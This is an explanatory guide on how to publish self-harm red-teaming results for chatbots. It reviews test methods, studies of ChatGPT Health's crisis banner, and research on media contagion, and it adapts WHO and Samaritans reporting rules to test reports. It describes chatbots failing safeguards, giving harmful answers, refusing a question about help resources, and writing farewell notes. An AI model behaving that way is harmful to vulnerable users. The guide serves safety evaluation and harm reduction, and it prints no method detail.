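# How to publish self-harm red-teaming results safely

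## Why publishing these test results is difficult

Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful output. In self-harm red-teaming, evaluators ask a chatbot about suicide and self-harm and check whether its answers could help or encourage someone to hurt themselves. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself. It is called suicide when the person intends to die, and clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when the person does not. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat the two as distinct behaviours but discuss them together because they often occur in the same people and AI systems can rarely determine which one a user has in mind.

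The results matter to the public because many people confide in chatbots when they are thinking about suicide. But an evaluator who reports a failed test has to describe something the chatbot should not have written, and a full description can expose vulnerable readers to the same material.

### How many people the results concern

The most widely used figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), that is about 1.8 million people a week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same rate to an older count of 900 million users and got 1.35 million.

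These totals are rough. OpenAI called its estimate an initial analysis, warned that it might change materially, and acknowledged that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations. Small errors matter at such low rates. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would by itself produce a rate of 0.10%, two thirds of the published figure. Missed conversations, on the other hand, would make the published figure too low. The rate is also more than a year old, and multiplying it by today's user count assumes that newer users resemble earlier ones. Even if the true number were a third of 1.8 million, it would still be about 600,000 people a week.

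### How a test works

An evaluator starts with a question or a persona, which is an invented person with an age, a situation and a state of mind. The evaluator usually sends this to the chatbot many times, because a chatbot can answer the same words differently each time. The transcript is the full record of prompts and responses. A rater, such as a clinician or another AI model, then judges each response against written criteria. The evaluator counts the responses that failed and reports a failure rate.

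A study by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his colleagues followed these steps closely. According to HealthDay (2025), the researchers wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, used clinicians' judgements to sort them into five levels of risk, and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the chatbots generally avoided the most dangerous questions, such as requests for specific instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm people.

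A direct answer can be the right one. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ChatGPT in the same study declined to answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, which is a different kind of failure. A percentage of "direct answers" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was asked.

Rating the responses is the least settled step. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge its models' responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two chatbots may reflect disagreement among raters as much as the chatbots' behavior. A failure rate also doesn't measure how often users are injured. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists as an unsolved problem how to evaluate the outcomes that matter for users.

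### Who publishes the results

Academic researchers publish in journals, with peer review and a formal account of method, but this is slow. Saltz and Leibowicz note that by the time a paper comes out, the developer may have fixed the problem and new problems may have appeared. Northeastern University reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had gained safeguards around suicide and self-harm over the previous year, while its researchers found that companies had left nearly every other mental health condition without the same protection. A test result from 2025 may therefore not reflect how a current model behaves.

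Advocacy groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate work faster and write for a general audience. In November 2025, the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media worked with Stanford Medicine psychiatrists to assess four leading chatbots as a source of mental health support for teenagers, and rated the risk "Unacceptable". The chatbots handled single, explicit messages about a crisis fairly well, but did much worse when warning signs emerged gradually over a long conversation.

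Nonprofit evaluators such as Transluce specialise in testing AI models. Other organisations build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases and scoring rules that let people repeat the same test on each new model. Saltz and Leibowicz describe two for mental health: VERA-MH, from the company Spring Health, and MindBench.AI, built in partnership with the National Alliance on Mental Illness.

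Developers also test their own systems, and the public sees only what they choose to release. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By its automated scoring, the updated GPT-5 model was 91% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI defined compliance itself. It also chose the conversations for their difficulty, and cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. At a Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026, hosted by OpenAI and attended by several other developers, participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria.

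### Two duties

Independent evaluators exist largely to fill that gap. When they publish, they have to hold companies accountable with evidence too specific to dismiss, while leaving out the most specific parts to keep readers safe.

A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, illustrates the conflict. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of invented patients and asked the tool how urgently each patient needed care. Fourteen of the descriptions involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and checked whether the tool displayed a banner linking to the 988 lifeline.

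The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions. For a 27-year-old patient who mentioned a method he had thought about, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave his symptoms alone, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Overall, it appeared for 1 of the 6 descriptions in which the patient had a method in mind and 3 of the 8 others. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the safeguard was "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity". Their results are strong evidence that the banner was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it was inverted. The variants of a description mostly gave the same result, so the 224 responses amount to little more than 14 separate observations, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups.

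OpenAI's reply did not address any of this. Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, reported that a company spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the model is continuously updated. A company could make the same two objections to almost any red-teaming result. They have some merit here, since Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they used written cases, tested at one point in time, and made the tool choose a single level of urgency where an ordinary conversation would have allowed a hedged answer.

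Evaluators can prepare for both objections by recording how they chose the prompts, which version of the product they tested and on what date, and by repeating the test after an update. None of this involves naming a self-harm method. A sceptic who wants to see the exact words is harder to answer, because the proof of the failure and the dangerous information may be in the same sentence.

Method detail is any information on how, with what, how much or where that would make self-harm easier. Publishing it is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A report can also do harm through contagion, which is suicidal behaviour that follows exposure to the suicidal behaviour of others, in person or through media. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after certain kinds of media coverage, and the Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after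 coverage of people who came through a crisis. The World Health Organization, Samaritans and other organisations issue reporting guidelines, which advise the media on how to cover suicide with these effects in mind.

Evaluators can ease the conflict in a few ways. Redaction means visibly removing part of a text and noting what kind of material is missing. Controlled access means giving unpublished material only to people who meet stated conditions. Coordinated disclosure means first telling the party who can fix a flaw, then publishing after an agreed or announced delay.

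### Who reads a public paper

Method detail matters more when a paper reaches people who aren't specialists. The ChatGPT Health paper is free to read online, and OpenAI, the developer, responded to it. Among researchers, Ranji discussed it in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* alongside another study of chatbots and triage, and invited readers to continue the conversation on LinkedIn. It reached policymakers through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose public monitor of AI incidents has a separate entry for the study.

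It is harder to show that people at risk read the paper or its coverage, but some probably did. ChatGPT users are interested in news about it, and OpenAI estimates that in any given week about 150 of every 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR evidently expected such readers, since it put the 988 number above the first line of its article.

These groups need different information. Developers need enough to find and fix the fault, and other researchers need enough to judge the test method. Policymakers mostly want to know how often the failure occurs and how serious it is. A person at risk may be glad to learn that a safeguard is unreliable and that a human helpline exists, but gains nothing from the name of a self-harm method.

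### From the paper to an AI-written summary

Most people who heard about the ChatGPT Health finding never read the journal article. They learned about it from a summary, often one based on another summary.

The paper prints the 27-year-old patient's line, including the method. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, handled this better in its press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The release left out the wording, advised anyone with thoughts of self-harm to contact 988 or go to an emergency department, and kept the caution that the study covered a single point in time. But it also dropped the count of 4 in 14 and changed what the invented patients had disclosed. Some of them had a method in mind in the paper, but the release said the alerts failed when "users described specific plans for self-harm". Clinicians treat thinking of a method and having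 a plan as different levels of danger, so the new phrase made the failure look more serious than the test had shown.

Trade news repeated the change. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) also refers to "users" with "specific plans". The article's writer seems to have worked from the release, because both texts mention guidelines from 56 medical societies, whereas the paper's count is 58 professional societies and consensus bodies.

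Mount Sinai edited the method out of its release, but the lead author, Ramaswamy, mentioned it to the press. Medical Brief, a South African news service for health professionals, published remarks in which he described the 27-year-old patient and repeated the line about the method.

Even less of the finding was reported on social media. A post from Medical Xpress (2026), dated 24 February, the day after publication, consists of the first three sentences of the release. It mentions "serious concerns" about the tool's suicide-crisis safeguards but omits the advice to contact 988 and the caution about timing, which were both far down the release. The points an evaluator most wants repeated in such posts need to be in the opening lines.

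The OECD's entry, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), also dates from 24 February. An AI system wrote its summary, and the page labels it as AI-generated and not an official view of the OECD. The page gives no helpline and does not mention the study's limitations. According to the summary, the tool failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases. This refers to 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, the tool never advised too little urgency. The summary does not mention that the patients were invented. The accompanying explanation, also AI-generated, refers to "actual instances" of harm to people, and the entry classifies the study as an AI incident, with injury and death among the types of harm.

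## What research says about media coverage and later suicides

After heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, more people die by suicide in the following weeks, and the increase is largest for the method reported. Researchers have documented this since the 1970s, and it is the main reason to think a careless red-teaming report could hurt someone. But almost all of the research concerns real deaths, and the person in distress in a red-teaming report is usually invented, so evaluators need to know which findings depend on a real death.

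### Coverage of celebrity deaths

The sociologist David Phillips started the modern research with *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), which found that suicides rose immediately after newspapers in Britain and the United States publicised suicide stories between 1947 and 1968. The rise was larger for stories with more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story ran. There is no obvious reason why another cause of suicide, such as a recession, would track the amount of newspaper coverage. Phillips called the pattern the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe whose hero kills himself and whose readers reportedly imitated him.

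The most thorough summary is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020). They found 31 studies that compared suicides before and after non-fictional media reports. They judged none to have a low risk of bias, and based their main results on the 20 with a moderate risk. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the whole population were 13% higher (14 studies, 95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). Where reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method were 30% higher (11 studies, 18% to 44%). The studies followed the population for between one week and two months, most often about four weeks.

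In an invented population of 10 million people with 100 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean 113 deaths in the month after the coverage, with a confidence interval from 108 to 118. The average person's risk of dying by suicide that month would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1.13 in 100,000. The 30% figure applies only to deaths by the reported method. If 20 of the usual 100 deaths were by that method, a 30% rise would mean 6 more deaths.

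Nobody could detect this rise from a single month's count. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of 100 by about 10 in either direction, so 113 would look unremarkable. Researchers need data covering either many celebrity deaths or a very large country.

The actor Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) fitted a statistical model to monthly US suicide counts from 1999 to July 2014 to forecast the next five months. The model predicted 16,849 suicides, but there were 18,690, which is 1,841 or 10.9% more. (The paper gives 9.85% because it divides by the actual number instead of the predicted one.) Deaths by the method that the press had reported were 32.3% above the forecast, while deaths by all other methods combined were 3.1% above it. The reported method accounted for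 roughly three quarters of the excess.

The model had performed well in a trial run on the same months of 2013, but suicides stayed near the top of its predicted range throughout 2015, long after most of the coverage had ended. Either the effect lasted far longer than researchers usually assume, or US suicides were rising for some other reason that accounts for part of the 1,841 excess suicides. Phillips's older method gives a smaller effect. He estimated the expected number of suicides in a month by averaging the same month one year earlier and one year later. For August 2014 this gives 3,746, compared with the model's 3,586. The 4,003 actual deaths were therefore 7% above expectation instead of 12%. A general upward trend is a weaker explanation for why suicides by one method rose so much more than suicides by other methods.

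Suicides don't always rise after a celebrity's suicide. Fink and colleagues point out that suicides in the Seattle area barely changed after the singer Kurt Cobain died in 1994, and suggest that restrained reporting and consistent prevention messages may have helped. The Seattle study counted only local deaths, so it can't show what happened in the rest of the country.

If coverage causes the increase in suicides, the increase should be larger where more people read the coverage. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) reviews an Austrian study in which suicides by one method rose after the press reported a celebrity's death by it. The rise was larger in regions where more people read the newspaper that had covered the death most extensively, with a correlation of 0.62. The study compared only nine regions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

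A second Austrian result is no stronger than the first. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) found that after an article appeared, the suicide rate changed by an average of 0.22 per 100,000 in areas where many people read the newspaper and by 0.09 elsewhere. These averages measure the size of the changes, regardless of whether the rate rose or fell. Weekly suicide rates fluctuate more in smaller populations, and the high-readership areas held at most 3.5 million of Austria's roughly 8 million people, so a gap like this would appear even if newspapers had no effect.

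### When readers learn a method

A how-to manual is the closest parallel to a transcript that works as a guide. In the early 1990s, a widely sold book in the United States recommended two methods of suicide. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared the year of publication with the year before. Deaths by one of the two methods rose from 334 to 437 (30.8%), and deaths by the other rose from 3,143 to 3,314 (5.4%). Deaths by every other method stayed the same, and so did the total number of suicides. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) found that deaths by one recommended method rose substantially in New York City, with no significant change in other methods or in the overall rate.

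The data don't show whether the book caused additional suicides or only shifted people from one method to another. The first method's 103 additional deaths are too many to explain by chance, but they would be undetectable in a national total of around 30,000 suicides a year, which varies by more than that from year to year by chance alone. Even a shift between methods could increase deaths if fewer people survive the new method.

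The recorded harm is greater for methods that most people have never heard of. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) studied the spread of three new methods, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. As these methods became popular, overall suicide rates generally rose by between 23% and 71%. If people had only been switching methods, the overall rate would have stayed flat. However, the two episodes in England and Wales each lasted more than 15 years, and much else changed in that time.

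A study of newspaper reporting in Taiwan links one of these epidemics to the press more directly. Each news item about the new method was associated with a 16% increase in deaths by that method the next day, while reports on other methods had no such association. Coverage also grew fastest before deaths by the method peaked. Deaths stayed high when newspapers later wrote less about the method, which suggests that a method can keep spreading without coverage once enough people know of it. By then, it may be too late to correct or quietly edit an online research paper.

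The 30% estimate in the 2020 meta-analysis doesn't cover this danger, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of emerging methods that accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the coverage began. If a chatbot describes an obscure method, the Taiwanese experience is a better guide to the possible harm than an average over celebrity deaths.

### Stories about people who came through a crisis

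Coverage may also prevent suicides. The 2010 Austrian study named this possibility the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of other ways out. The researchers collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers over six months. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week starting on publication day with the rate in an earlier week, then checked which kinds of article were associated with rises or falls.

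The weekly suicide rate was on average 0.08 per 100,000 lower after articles about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. These articles made up about 9% of the sample. The rate was 0.13 higher after articles focused on expert opinion and 0.14 higher after those focused on research and statistics. This result is uncomfortable for evaluators because a red-teaming report has more in common with the last two groups than with a story of recovery.

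The figures are too large to take literally, though. The hypothetical population of 10 million has about 23 suicides a week, so a fall of 0.08 per 100,000 would mean 8 fewer deaths, or about a third. A single newspaper article is very unlikely to have that effect. Articles in the same newspaper in the same week were also counted against the same deaths, so the 497 articles provide far fewer independent observations. The researchers also tested more than 40 characteristics, and a couple would be expected to look statistically significant by chance.

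Some of the individual results also conflict with common advice. About a fifth of the articles contained what the researchers coded as a step-by-step guide to a method, and these showed no significant association with later suicides. Articles that printed contact details for a support service were associated with a slight rise, which was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for other features of the articles. The study could not isolate the effect of a single feature, so these results don't show that guides are harmless or that helplines are dangerous, and its encouraging results need the same caution.

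A larger study in Toronto, *Is the narrative the message* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern for recovery stories. The researchers analysed 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014. They classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because the articles reported a celebrity's suicide or described the method used in another person's. They classed another 355 as potentially protective because the articles included content such as a message of hope or an alternative to suicide, and described no attempt or death. Suicides rose or levelled off in the four weeks after potentially harmful articles were published, and fell after potentially protective ones. They changed little after the remaining articles, which included reports of non-celebrity deaths that left out the method.

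That last comparison is useful to anyone deciding whether to print a method, but its design is weak. Toronto's newspapers ran about two harmful articles a day and one or two protective ones a week, so almost any week used as the "before" period already contained both kinds.

Randomised trials give better evidence because the researchers decide who reads what. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. Their main analysis used follow-up results from 569 people already vulnerable to suicide, drawn from six of the trials. Those who saw a personal story of recovery had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who saw unrelated material. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39), or about 2 points on a scale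 where most people score between 40 and 60. Four trials measured attitudes towards seeking help or intentions to seek it, and the pooled result showed no clear change.

The trials found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts that lasted at most four weeks, as far as anyone measured. They don't show that fewer people died, because a trial would need a very large number of participants to show that.

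Recovery stories can also have bad effects on some readers. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues gave 172 patients in Vienna, nearly all in hospital, one of two newspaper articles. One was an interview with a person who had come close to a suicide attempt, called a crisis line and recovered. The other covered a local campaign to rebuild a lakeside railway track. Both mentioned the crisis line.

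Among the 99 patients with mood disorders such as depression, suicidal thoughts were slightly lower a week after reading the interview (0.15 standard deviations below the control group). Among the 73 with other diagnoses, they were slightly higher immediately after reading (0.19 above), although the paper is inconsistent about whether this was statistically significant. The interview also briefly lowered readers' mood. The doctors had excluded anyone at imminent risk, so the trial cannot show how those patients would have reacted.

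### How coverage might affect readers

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these effects. They matter here because a chatbot report could trigger some of them and not others.

**Identification.** People may imitate someone they resemble or admire. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide*, another Austrian study, found the strongest evidence of imitation among people of the same sex and age group as the person in the news. Only celebrity status predicted an increase in total suicides. An increase was less likely when the press described the person who died as a suspected or convicted criminal, which is consistent with admiration playing a part. In the 2020 meta-analysis, suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities. The entertainer studies tended to examine one very famous person each, so the difference may be due to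 fame rather than profession.

A report can teach readers about a method they didn't know, as in the Taiwanese case. It can also make a familiar method come to mind more easily, which *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* calls raising its "cognitive availability". Identification can't easily explain the results of the manual studies, since the book's influence didn't depend on a celebrity's death. The information alone seems to have changed what some people did.

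Frequent coverage may normalise suicide by making it seem like an ordinary response to trouble. In the 2010 study, suicides rose after repeated stories about the same death and after articles that referred to a suicide "epidemic". This explanation is difficult to test on its own because repeated stories also reach more people and give them more chances to identify with the person or remember the method.

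**Awareness of alternatives.** A reader may learn that a crisis can pass and that someone is available to help. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) describes social learning theory, which holds that people pick up behaviour by watching others. If people can learn suicide as a response to a problem, they can presumably learn a different response. The Vienna trial offers a little support. Patients who read the interview were briefly more willing to call a crisis line than those who read about the railway. Both articles promoted the line, so the story seems to have had an effect beyond that of the phone number. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) concludes from earlier research that the protective effect occurs mainly with personal stories.

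### How far to trust the findings

Apart from the trials, nearly all the studies above compare totals for whole populations. They show that suicides rose after coverage, but not that the people who died had seen it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say their meta-analysis could not test causation. They also summarise some evidence from individuals that exposure to suicide stories can worsen mood and increase suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have considered suicide before.

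Celebrity studies are also harder to interpret because the death and the coverage happen at about the same time. Fans grieve, talk to one another and post online, which newspapers can't control. Some of the 13% increase may be a response to losing the celebrity, in which case more careful articles would prevent only part of it. The increase in deaths by the reported method is better evidence that coverage has an effect, because people have to learn from somewhere which method the celebrity used.

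The averages may also be too high if researchers tend to publish only when they find a rise. The 2020 meta-analysis found signs of this in the celebrity studies, where small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. It found none in the studies of the reported method, but with only 11 of them it could easily have missed a problem. Adding the lower-quality studies reduced the 13% estimate to 10%, as did keeping only one of the three studies about Robin Williams.

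The results also vary between studies by much more than chance would explain. The 13% is an average over very different cases, from world-famous actors to regional politicians, so it is a poor prediction for any one of them.

Reviews that count studies give even less consistent results. Sisask and Värnik found that most of the 56 papers they reviewed supported a link between coverage and suicidal behaviour, while four found no association and five were unclear. They warned that researchers may not report null results. Domaradzki later counted 98 research articles, of which 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, 4 protection and 9 mixed results. An earlier review by Steven Stack, discussed in the 2020 meta-analysis, found a Werther effect in only 36% of 55 studies. The reviews selected studies differently, and a count gives small and large studies the same weight, so the percentages are a poor guide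 to the size of the effect. They do show that many kinds of coverage have no measurable effect.

Coverage of celebrity suicides probably increases suicides, though by somewhat less than 13% on average. The evidence that publicizing a method influences which method people choose is stronger, because it comes from studies of celebrity deaths, a manual and a newly spreading method, which have different weaknesses. Protective coverage reduces suicidal thoughts slightly, but it hasn't been shown to reduce deaths.

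### What carries over to a report on a chatbot

None of these studies or reviews examined people who read red-teaming reports. Any claim about such readers, including that they are at risk, is an inference from research on other kinds of media.

The findings on method carry over most easily to red-teaming reports, because a reader can use instructions whether an author or a chatbot wrote them, even if they are labelled "unsafe output". The manual recommended its methods, and many people presumably bought it for that information. A red-teaming report condemns the response, and most of its readers come for other reasons, so a smaller share of them would probably act on it. But a free online paper can reach people who were searching for a method and had no interest in AI.

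Identification should be much weaker when nobody has died. Some might remain, because evaluators often give their invented users an age, a job and a reason for despair, and a reader in the same position could recognise themselves. The Werther research applies almost directly, however, to reports about a real person who died after using a chatbot. Most such people are not celebrities, which should reduce the effect. One of the American studies in Sisask and Värnik's review found that suicides also rose after coverage of people who weren't famous, but by less.

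The nearest evidence on reports that name no method and describe no death comes from research on general coverage of suicide, and it is mixed. In the 2020 meta-analysis, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which was indistinguishable from zero (the confidence interval ran from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise). This is limited reassurance because the figure is for one article. If the effects multiply, ten additional articles could mean anything from a 3% fall to an 8% rise. The result also rests on only five studies, most of which followed the population for a day or so, and it does not separate careful articles from lurid ones.

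An older American study, *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), found more cause for concern. It reported that suicides rose by 6.87% among teenagers after such stories, compared with 0.45% among adults, and that general or feature stories had as large an effect as news of a particular death. If that were right, a television report about chatbots and suicide could do harm without mentioning anyone who had died. Later work weakened the finding. Sisask and Värnik list a 1988 study that found no significant association between newscasts and teenage suicides, and a 1989 study that found an association only for a particular period.

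The Austrian articles based on experts and statistics are another warning, but perhaps one that applies less broadly than it seems. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues noticed that these articles often included sensational claims, for example about an epidemic or worsening social problems. An evaluator can report a failure rate without such claims. A headline saying that millions of people are asking chatbots how to die would be closer to what the Austrian newspapers printed.

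The evidence that coverage can be protective is less useful to evaluators, because the trials tested stories of recovery and evaluators report failure rates. Adding a helpline number to a report takes little effort and may help someone, but the Vienna trial can't show how much, because both groups saw the number. No study here supports the idea that a helpline number at the end of an article offsets the harm of describing a suicide method in it. Changing the article itself is more promising, and *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviews whether guidelines for journalists lead to such changes.

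The number of additional deaths also depends on the size of the audience. Suppose 10,000 people read a paper and their risk of suicide is the same as in the invented population, so one death every ten months would be normal. Even if the paper had the full effect of a celebrity's death, a 13% increase for one month would add about 0.013 deaths. If news coverage carried the same material to 10 million people, the same increase would add 13. The real numbers could be higher, because people at risk may be more likely to read such a report, or far lower, because nobody famous has died. In either case, the deaths would be spread across many places and hidden by normal variation in the statistics, so an evaluator who publishes a method will almost certainly never find out whether it hurt anyone.

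## What suicide-reporting guidelines ask, applied to chatbot transcripts

Suicide-prevention organisations have written reporting rules for journalists because journalists, like evaluators, can't learn safe reporting by trial and error. The international rules are in *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization (WHO) produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). It is the fourth edition of a guide first published in 2000, and most national guidelines broadly agree with it. WHO wrote it mainly for reporters and editors, but also for anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide, which includes evaluators.

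### The 14 recommendations

Six of the recommendations are things journalists should do. They should tell readers where to get help, preferably at the start of the story, and keep the list of services short, because a long one leaves people unsure whom to contact. They should explain the facts about suicide without repeating myths, since readers tend to remember the myth and forget the correction. They should report how people cope with suicidal thoughts and find help. They should take particular care when reporting celebrity deaths and when interviewing bereaved people or people who have been suicidal. Journalists should also recognise that the work can affect them.

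The other eight are things to avoid. Journalists should not make suicide the top story, repeat the story unduly, describe the method or name the place. They should avoid language that sensationalises, romanticises or normalises suicide, or presents it as a solution to problems, and should not explain a death by a single cause. Headlines should not be sensational or mention the method or place, and should preferably leave out the word "suicide". WHO also advises against using photographs, recordings or links, or reporting the details of a suicide note.

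WHO is most concerned about how stories report the method. It asks journalists not to give the type, brand, quantity or combination of drugs, or to say how the person obtained them. An editor who decides to mention a method anyway should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. WHO asks for extra caution with rare methods, which fits the evidence from Taiwan.

The rule on suicide notes also covers final text messages and last social media posts, even if they are already public. WHO reasons that a news story reaches people who would never have seen the original. For the same reason, an evaluator can't justify printing method details by pointing out that they are already online.

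Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (June 2026) condenses similar advice into ten points for the UK and Ireland. Samaritans adds that journalists should never suggest that a death was quick, easy, painless or inevitable. They should not link to websites or forums that promote suicide, and should preferably close the comments section. Samaritans also warns that a recovery story can lead to imitation if it names a method, and asks for particular restraint when the person who died was young.

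WHO wants headlines to leave out the word "suicide" unless the story is about prevention, while Samaritans asks only that they avoid methods and dramatic terms.

### Whether any guideline covers AI

Neither set of recommendations mentions AI. The omission is understandable in the WHO guide, which came out in 2023, but Samaritans published its current text after many news stories about deaths linked to chatbots. Samaritans' separate *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, exposing users to information about methods, and calls on the UK government to bring all AI chatbot platforms under the Online Safety Act. The briefing addresses government rather than people who write about chatbots. IASP's 2026 media brief still refers journalists to the 2023 WHO guide and to Samaritans.

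The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Communicating about AI Chatbots and Mental Health* discusses chatbots directly, but it is meant to help American public health staff explain the risks of using a chatbot in place of a therapist, not to guide decisions about how much of a harmful response to print. A sentence in the Editors' Codebook's *Reporting suicide*, a commentary on the British newspapers' code of practice, is more relevant. It endorses alerting the public to harmful online content but advises care over the level of detail. This is sound advice for evaluators too, but the commentary doesn't explain how to apply it to a transcript.

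### The rules as instructions for a test report

The table below adapts the 14 WHO recommendations and two additions from Samaritans. The last column shows how well each one suits a test in which nobody died.

| Rule for journalists | Instruction for a test report | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to get help | Put a helpline near the top of the paper, the summary and any data page | Good |
| Explain the facts about suicide | Describe what a safe answer would have contained; if a response repeated a myth, give the fact first | Good |
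| Report stories of coping | Include the responses that guided the user towards help, and what they had in common | Partial: a good response is not a recovery story |
| Take care with celebrity deaths | Do not base a persona on a famous person who died, or open the paper with that death | Partial |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved or previously suicidal people | Show contributors the passages about them before publication, and protect their privacy | Only where real people take part |
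| Recognise that the work can affect you | Share out the reading of transcripts, and offer raters support | Good |
| Do not make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | Publish the findings together, not one alarming response at a time | Poor: a safety warning needs attention |
| Do not describe the method | Remove method detail from prompts, responses, personas, appendices, code and file names | Good |
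| Do not name the place | Remove places, and any type of place that suggests a method | Good |
| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Describe the failure in plain words; do not quote a response that praises or justifies suicide | Good |
| Do not reduce a suicide to a single cause | Do not claim that a chatbot caused a death, or that a failed test shows it would | Good, but easy to misuse |
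| Do not use sensational headlines | Keep methods and quoted responses out of titles and headings | Partial: researchers search for the word "suicide" |
| Do not use photographs, recordings or links | Do not publish screenshots of harmful output or links to saved conversations | Good |
| Do not report the details of a suicide note | Do not print a farewell note that a model wrote, or a real person's last messages to a chatbot | Good |
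| Samaritans: never call a method quick, easy, painless or effective | Do not reproduce or summarise a response that compares methods | Good |
| Samaritans: do not link to sites that promote suicide | Do not publish a prompt that reliably produces harmful output | Partial: adapted from a rule about websites |

The method rule has to cover prompts because evaluators often write the dangerous details themselves. The ChatGPT Health paper, for example, printed a method in its description of an invented patient. Blacking out only the chatbot's answer would have left that method visible.

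The rule on suicide notes needs more adaptation. WHO warns that a note may romanticise the death, lead readers to identify with the person who died, and distress the family. No family is bereaved when a model writes a note, but the note may still romanticise suicide, and a reader could copy it. Researchers need only report that the model wrote one, how many attempts it took, and whether the model offered help first.

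The last row treats a working prompt like a link to a forum with information about methods, because both can lead people to that information. The prompt may be worse, because the chatbot can answer follow-up questions. But the prompt stops working once the developer fixes the fault, so evaluators may then have less reason to withhold it, provided it contains no method detail and fails on other chatbots too.

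### Where the rules fit badly

WHO wrote its rules for stories about real deaths, but some of them also apply to transcripts with invented users. WHO states that its core principles cover films, television shows and stage plays, whose characters are also fictional, and its reason for leaving out the method doesn't depend on a real death. An evaluator with no real cases can ignore the advice on celebrities and bereaved families.

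The WHO guide hardly discusses non-suicidal self-harm, so evaluators have to extend its rules themselves. The rules on method, images and sensational language transfer easily.

The guidelines don't cover technical evidence such as prompts, appendices, datasets or code. A reporter can usually omit the method without making a story less convincing, but an evaluator who omits it may be removing the evidence for the finding. The closest guidance is Samaritans' advice on reporting inquests, the public hearings at which a coroner establishes how someone died. Samaritans accepts that the coroner needs explicit detail but advises reporters to leave much of it out, because it is often inappropriate for a wider audience. Evaluators can likewise give the full transcript to the developer, or to a reviewer who has to judge the test, and publish a version without method detail.

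Unlike a newspaper's account of an inquest, a redacted paper is not backed by a public hearing and a coroner's official finding. This weakens the comparison, because readers who distrust the paper have only the evaluator's word unless someone independent has seen the original.

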